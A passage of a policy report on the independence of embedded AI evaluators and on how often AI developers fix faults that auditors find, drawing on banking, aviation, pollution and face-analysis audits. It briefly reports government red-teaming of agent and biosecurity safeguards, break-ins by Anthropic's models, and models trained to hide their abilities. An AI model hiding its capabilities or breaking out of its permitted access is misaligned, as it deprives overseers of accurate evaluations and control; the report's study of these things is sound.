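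METR's staff are much less exposed to company pressure than Boeing's representatives were, because Anthropic doesn't employ them or decide on their promotions. The representatives were more like internal auditors. Their case still suggests that someone other than the company should regularly survey embedded evaluators about pressure and publish the results, which would cost little. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve new representatives and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work. No comparable law protects an evaluator inside an AI company.

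### Examiners inside banks

Amodei and Anthropic prefer to compare embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators station in large banks. This comparison is closer because bank examiners work for an outside body, but their history isn't entirely reassuring.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and a former banker, to find out why its supervisors hadn't seen the crisis coming. Beim interviewed about two dozen people for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). Many told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One said they saw this regulatory capture begin within three weeks.

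Beim's interviewees also described a culture inside the New York Fed in which people feared contradicting their bosses and weakened findings to reach agreement. Moving the examiners out of the banks wouldn't have fixed that. Beim's report has no comparison group, and people looking back on a crisis may be quick to blame deference for what was partly a failure to understand the risks.

Other research suggests that closeness can do more good than harm. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after American bank regulators closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same place and period. The loss of local knowledge apparently outweighed any benefit from weaker local ties. But a field office is still separate from the bank, so the study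 doesn't show whether supervisors working inside the bank would do even better.

| | Boeing's representatives | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | A regulator | A non-profit |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | It chose and managed them | No | Yes |
| Power over the company | Can withhold an approval | The regulator can order changes | None |
| What the public sees | Very little | Very little | Reports, with the company's redactions |

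Bank examiners can influence a bank even though their reports are confidential, because the regulator they work for can penalise it. METR, an AI evaluator, has no such power, so it puts pressure on developers mainly by publishing its findings. Redactions therefore reduce the influence of an evaluator like METR far more than confidentiality reduces a bank examiner's.

### Rotation and job offers

Companies and evaluators could rotate people in and out before friendships affect their judgement. The evidence on rotating audit partners in finance is mixed, but auditors of supplier factories reported fewer violations at places they had visited before. If Beim's interviewee was right that three weeks is long enough for judgement to suffer, no practical rotation would be fast enough. An evaluator who needs three months to understand a company's systems would have nine productive months in a one-year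 posting but only three in a six-month posting. Yearly postings with an overlap between old and new staff seem a reasonable compromise, although they would occupy a large share of the few people qualified to do the work.

Rotating auditors doesn't prevent the companies they audit from offering them jobs. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they moved, but didn't inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had, if anything, been tougher than their colleagues. This may be because law firms value lawyers who have shown they can win difficult cases, while a company may prefer to hire an analyst who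 treated it favorably.

An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic is in a position more like that of the credit analysts. Since 2004, American law has required senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job with a bank they recently examined. Embedded evaluators could accept the same restriction and a ban on job discussions during a posting. Some good candidates would turn down a posting on those terms because developers pay very well.

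### Money from elsewhere

METR already gets its money from sources other than Anthropic. It reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and the only material support Anthropic gave it for the acceleration study was free use of models. But Anthropic could refuse requests, drop part of the study and redact the evidence. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

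Outside pay alone can't make an embedded evaluator independent. In Gujarat, an auditor paid from a pool could measure a factory's smoke because the law required audits. An AI evaluator with a secure income can still lose access if the company withdraws its invitation. A legal right of access that only a regulator could end would help more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators part of American law, and Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on their funding, access and independence by 15 December. According to The Decoder, the company has also suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers can't shop for a lenient one. These proposals would be much more valuable if the law also limited the developer's power over redactions.

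### A second team off site

People who have never met the company's staff could check the embedded team's work. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) supports this idea. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers could compare how they rated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study shows that a team's judgement can depend heavily on who is on it, though it can't show that every extra downgrade was right.

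How much a second team adds depends on what it can see. In the earlier example, auditors found 80 of 100 serious faults and reported 60. Suppose those auditors were the embedded team, and an off-site team that could only query the model found 30 faults, spread evenly across the 100. The off-site team would add 12 of the 40 unreported faults, bringing the total reported to 72. If it could also read the embedded team's working notes, and those listed all 80 faults, the total would rise to 86.

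The off-site team should therefore get the notes, but only after writing down its own first impressions. Otherwise, it may adopt the embedded team's view. The off-site team would need strict security because the notes would contain some of the company's most valuable secrets. The company must also not be able to edit the notes.

### A referee for redactions

A separate reviewer could decide which redactions are justified. METR has done something similar for redactions Anthropic made to its own risk reports. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted versions of one report and found the redactions justified on balance, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report against four criteria. But when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, METR could disclose that evidence was missing but couldn't overrule the decision.

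A US government panel that hears appeals against decisions to keep documents classified has released at least some more information from most of the documents it has ruled on. This is a good reason to doubt that an organisation will judge its own secrets strictly. It doesn't mean that most classified material should be public, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong.

A referee for AI reports would need to know enough about the technology to judge whether a detail could help a competitor or an attacker, and should have no ties to the developer or its rivals. The company would have to explain each redaction, and the referee could order publication, approve a vaguer version or keep the material secret for a fixed time. An estimate of algorithmic progress that would help a rival today may be harmless in 18 months. Delayed publication would come too late to inform decisions about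 the current model, but it would let outsiders check whether the evaluators had been right.

Of the four remedies, a referee addresses the problem that most clearly limited METR's report, and it is cheap compared with a second embedded team. Developers will probably object to letting an outsider publish what they regard as trade secrets, but letting them appeal to a court before publication could ease much of that concern.

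### Records worth keeping

Evaluators could more easily establish whether embedding weakens their judgement if they started keeping the right records now. After each assessment, the off-site team could rate the same evidence without seeing the embedded team's conclusions. If the two teams disagreed only because the evidence was uncertain, the embedded team should give the company the better rating in about half of their disagreements. Out of 20 disagreements, the probability of it doing so in 15 or more by chance is only about 2 per cent. Evaluators should also record how long each embedded person has worked at the company. If the gap between the teams' ratings grew the longer people stayed, that would be strong evidence of capture and would show how often people need to rotate.

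To measure bias in redactions without revealing secrets, the referee could sort the evidence into items favourable and unfavourable to the company, then publish the share of each that the company redacted. If the company redacted 30 of 60 favourable items and 32 of 40 unfavourable ones, the rates would be 50 and 80 per cent. The unfavourable items might be more sensitive, but the company would have to explain why.

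Evaluators could also test how much access helps by repeating the hidden-objective exercise with more teams, a variety of planted faults, and access to different combinations of weights, data and staff interviews. If deep access raised the chance of success from 25 to 75 per cent, about 15 teams with deep access and 15 without would usually be enough to show it, by the statistical standard of the trials proposed earlier. Many of the teams could be made up of AI agents.

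After an incident at a company with embedded evaluators, investigators should read the evaluators' earlier notes. If the notes never mention the fault, the evaluators probably lacked the access or skill to find it. If the notes describe it but the published report doesn't, investigators should find out whether the evaluators or the company left it out. The record should also show how long each evaluator kept its access after publishing a conclusion the company disliked. If evaluators regularly disagreed with developers about the overall level of risk, published their reasons and stayed, Chiodo and Edwards would have been too pessimistic. If evaluators lost access after such disagreements, or never disagreed even when serious incidents followed, developers would have little basis for calling them independent.

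## Whether companies act on what auditors find

Even an evaluator with deep access and the right to publish must rely on the developer to fix any fault it finds in a frontier model. In November 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published a study of how often developers visibly fix such faults.

### Counting responses

Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

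They then looked for each company's response. A response counted if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found such a response to 25 of the 179 findings and none to the other 154 (86 per cent).

Policymakers responded slightly more often, to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case. This supports the campaigners who say that evaluators' findings rarely lead to limits on developers. However, for most of the period, few governments had a law that allowed them to impose such limits.

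The Belfer Center study judged hazards by developers' own frameworks, so companies can't easily object that they never accepted those risks as serious. But according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks it examined focus on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The study's results are therefore weak evidence of how companies respond when an auditor finds, for example, that a hiring tool discriminates.

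### What a missing record can mean

The 86 per cent figure does not measure how often companies failed to act. A company may keep quiet about a fix because the details would help attackers or because a plaintiff could use them in court. It may correct the fault in its next model and announce only that safeguards have improved, and that announcement would not meet the study's test of attribution. It may also have good reason to do nothing if the finding is wrong.

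If companies had fixed half of the 154 faults without announcing it, the true share fixed would be 57 per cent. If they had fixed none of the 154, the share would be at most 14 per cent, because some announced mitigations may not work.

Relying on published reports could bias the result in either direction. A fault that a developer fixes during private testing may never appear in a published report, so the study would miss some prompt repairs. It would also miss findings that developers suppressed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes exit clauses that let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so the public learns only that a review took place.

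Even if developers often fix faults without announcing it, the lack of a record causes problems. A hospital choosing a model can't tell whether the developer has fixed a fault the hospital has read about, and the next evaluator may waste time looking for it again.

### A repeated audit of face analysis

Repeating the original test can show whether a company has fixed a fault, whatever it announces. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the gender-classification systems mentioned earlier, which were less accurate for darker-skinned women. The first auditors had tested three companies' software on photographs of members of parliament in May 2017. They sent the companies the results that December and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two more companies.

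| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

IBM released a new version about two months after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about six months. None of the companies had hired the auditors, and no law required a response. But each could see that the auditors had named its competitors too, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals.

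Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't show whether they improved more slowly than the three audited companies. Those three might also have improved without the audit, although their large gains for the group with the highest error rates suggest that the audit influenced them.

IBM's figures show why someone other than the company should do the re-test. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate almost five times as high.

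Companies may also fix only what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software had its smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both companies had faced public audits. A company can avoid this problem by dropping a faulty feature. Twitter largely stopped using a photo-cropping algorithm after outside researchers and its own staff found that it favoured white faces, as Verma and colleagues recount.

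### Fixes after government tests

Developers of frontier models have also acted on outsiders' findings. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a customer's behalf. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the customer on other sites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the demonstration attack worked about half the time, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day of being told about them.

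The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies or how it trained its filters. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

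*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work at Anthropic. The company patched several weaknesses that government testers had found in its filters. After one attack worked on many kinds of harmful request, it redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. The worry about face analysis was that companies would fix only the tested fault, and this redesign went further.

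The public evidence for these fixes comes almost entirely from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the work voluntary and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. A statement from NIST, the US standards agency, does the same. Neither company published success rates for the same attacks before and after its changes, so outsiders can't judge the improvement as they can for face analysis.

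Some changes in 2026 are harder to credit to outside auditors. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents. It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of security practices. These changes followed break-ins by Anthropic's models, and the company disclosed those break-ins itself.

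In the 2025 cases, the developers had invited the testers and had good commercial reasons to act on the findings. A flaw that lets a stranger impersonate customers threatens the product, and OpenAI could fix it in a day. Acting on a finding that a model is too dangerous to release would cost a developer far more. The 2025 fixes don't show that a developer would withhold a model because of an outsider's finding.

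### More inspections, little less pollution

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of the idea that more frequent audits might help when companies ignore some findings. The study was done with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where the 2013 experiment on auditor pay also took place. This time, the regulator's own staff inspected the companies.

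J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes the experiment in its project summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to extra inspections, so the regulator couldn't choose which plants received them. Each of the 481 would get at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

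The number of inspections doubled, and so did the chance that inspectors cited a plant for a violation, but the plants were no more likely to be penalised and their compliance rose only slightly. *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion* rejects the explanation that the regulator was unwilling to punish, because it often penalised extreme violators and followed up random inspections in the same way as its own inspections.

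The researchers think the random inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator decided for itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. If ten of 100 factories are extreme violators and the regulator punishes only those, ten random visits will find one on average, but ten visits of the regulator's own choosing will find five if its suspicions are right half the time. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as one added at random.

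Gujarat's regulator had strong powers and used them, but most of the extra findings were too minor to bring a penalty. This suggests that a lack of consequences is not the only reason audits fail. Adding audits may achieve little unless they uncover faults that someone is prepared to act on.

A city with many hiring tools could follow Gujarat's regulator and first audit the tools that draw the most complaints. It should still choose some at random, because people who don't know that a tool rejected them can't complain. Gujarat's regulator also had poor information about pollution, and the researchers calculated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Targeting matters less for frontier developers, because there are few enough to audit them all.

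### What follows a bad finding in other industries

The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal rules for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the repairs could make AI companies respond more consistently.

American aviation has some of the strictest rules on fixing known safety problems. When the FAA, the aviation regulator, finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders specific work by a set time. Airlines can't legally fly an aircraft if the work isn't done by then. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but only ordered a change to the flight manual. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash, then required new software, a sensor test and a test flight before each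 plane carried passengers again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the transport secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The board publishes the replies and tracks what happens next. It has said that recipients adopt more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That rate isn't comparable with the Belfer Center's 14 per cent, because the board makes its recommendations after accidents, when the pressure to act is greatest, and may pursue them for years.

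If the US Food and Drug Administration finds serious violations at a drug factory, it can send a warning letter that asks for a written answer within 15 working days. The letter is formally advisory, but the agency publishes it and can seize products, seek a court order or refuse to approve new drugs made at the factory. The agency closes the case only after checking that the company has corrected the violations.

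Since 1995, US law has required financial auditors who find that an American public company has probably broken the law in a way that seriously affects its accounts to report this to the board of directors if managers don't deal with it. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC, the securities regulator. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report by the next business day.

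| Finding | Duty to answer | Deadline | Re-test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe aircraft (US) | Airlines must do the ordered work | Set in each directive | Checks of aircraft and records | Aircraft can't legally fly |
| Violations at a drug factory (US) | The agency expects a written answer | 15 working days | Usually another inspection | Seizure, court orders, refused approvals |
| Illegal acts at a public company (US) | Company must inform the SEC | One business day | Next yearly audit | Fines and lawsuits |
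| Failings at a large online platform (EU) | Platform must follow the auditor's advice or explain why not | One month | Next yearly audit | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| Biased hiring tool (New York City) | None beyond publishing the audit | None | Next yearly audit | None under the audit law |
| Failings at a frontier developer (Illinois, from 2028) | Developer must publish the audit | 30 days | Next yearly audit | Fines if the developer has broken the act |
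| Fault found in a voluntary test of a frontier model | None | None | If the developer agrees | None |

The EU's platform audits have all four elements, at least on paper. A platform can reject the auditor's advice, but it has to give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. These audits cover the algorithms that determine what people see, so AI auditing already has a working model of a duty to respond to auditors' advice.

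Frontier developers face fewer obligations, though governments can impose some sanctions. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements this law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

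Laws that enforce developers' frameworks are only as strict as the frameworks. METR notes that the frameworks call for stronger security and limits on deployment as a model approaches dangerous abilities, which amounts to a self-imposed duty to act. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth", and that some lack independent audits or don't make clear who has authority to decide. Both groups want stricter rules and chose demanding standards, so the specific gaps they identify matter more than the scores.

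Developers already accept deadlines for ordinary software faults. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* sets a target of three business days for acknowledging security vulnerability reports. The policy directs reports about AI safety to separate channels. Meeting a similar target for those reports would take OpenAI little effort, although acknowledging a fault is much easier than fixing it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller process, in which the company would record what it changed and why, then send this record to the auditor and to the public body that oversees auditors. The auditor would re-test the system where people use it and check that the correction hadn't caused related faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours publishing auditors' recommendations beside the developer's responses. Publishing both would be a sensible first step because, like the accident investigators'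 system, it needs no new power to punish anyone.

### Are missing consequences the main limit?

In the earlier example of 100 serious faults, auditors found 80 and reported 60, and companies fixed 15. Perfect detection or perfect reporting alone would add at most five repairs, but if companies fixed everything auditors reported, they would fix 60. If the real figures are anything like these, the main limit on audits is the lack of consequences for companies that ignore the findings. This is consistent with the survey in which 80 per cent of auditors had seen recommendations go unheeded, and with New York's hiring law, which sets no pass mark.

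When dangers are hard to find, detection may limit audits more than repair does. Suppose auditors find only 30 of 100 hidden faults and report three quarters of them, and companies fix 57 per cent of those reported. That would be the repair rate if companies had silently fixed half of the Belfer Center's unanswered findings. Companies would then fix about 13 faults. Fixing every reported fault would raise that to 22 or 23, while finding every fault would raise it to about 43. Auditors have struggled to identify models trained to hide their abilities, so detection may be the main limit for some of the most serious risks.

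Companies may also fail to act on a finding because the testing was weak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time, which can make their results less rigorous. A developer may then have good reason to doubt a result, even if its own limits on access caused the weakness. The available data also leave out most testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers do most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves, and outsiders can't tell how often they act on those results.

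When outsiders have already found a fault and described it clearly, the lack of consequences for the company is probably the main reason it goes unfixed. But adding sanctions alone could backfire, because a company with more to lose from a bad report has more reason to look for a lenient auditor or withhold the result. If sanctions doubled the repair rate in the first example to 50 per cent but cut the share of faults reported from 75 to 40 per cent, companies would fix 16 faults instead of 15. Penalties therefore make it more important that someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

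Evaluators could find out how common silent fixes are by repeating the original tests for a random sample of the 154 findings, on both the old version of each model and its successor. They would also need a comparison, because newer models may lose some faults that nobody reported. For this, they could search the old versions for similar unreported faults and check whether those had disappeared too. If 60 per cent of the reported faults had gone but only 20 per cent of the unreported ones had, companies would probably be acting on far more findings than they disclose. If the two shares were about equal, the reports would have made little difference.

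A second study could test whether the prospect of a public re-test leads developers to fix more faults. Evaluators would send developers their less dangerous findings and, for a random half, warn that they would re-test in 90 days and publish the result. They would re-test the other half at the same time without warning. About 60 findings in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share of faults fixed from 25 to 50 per cent, but more would be needed if many concerned the same model. Developers should also give a reason whenever they decline to fix something, and a second evaluator could check those reasons. If many of the disputed findings turned out to be wrong, better testing would be more urgent than tougher penalties.
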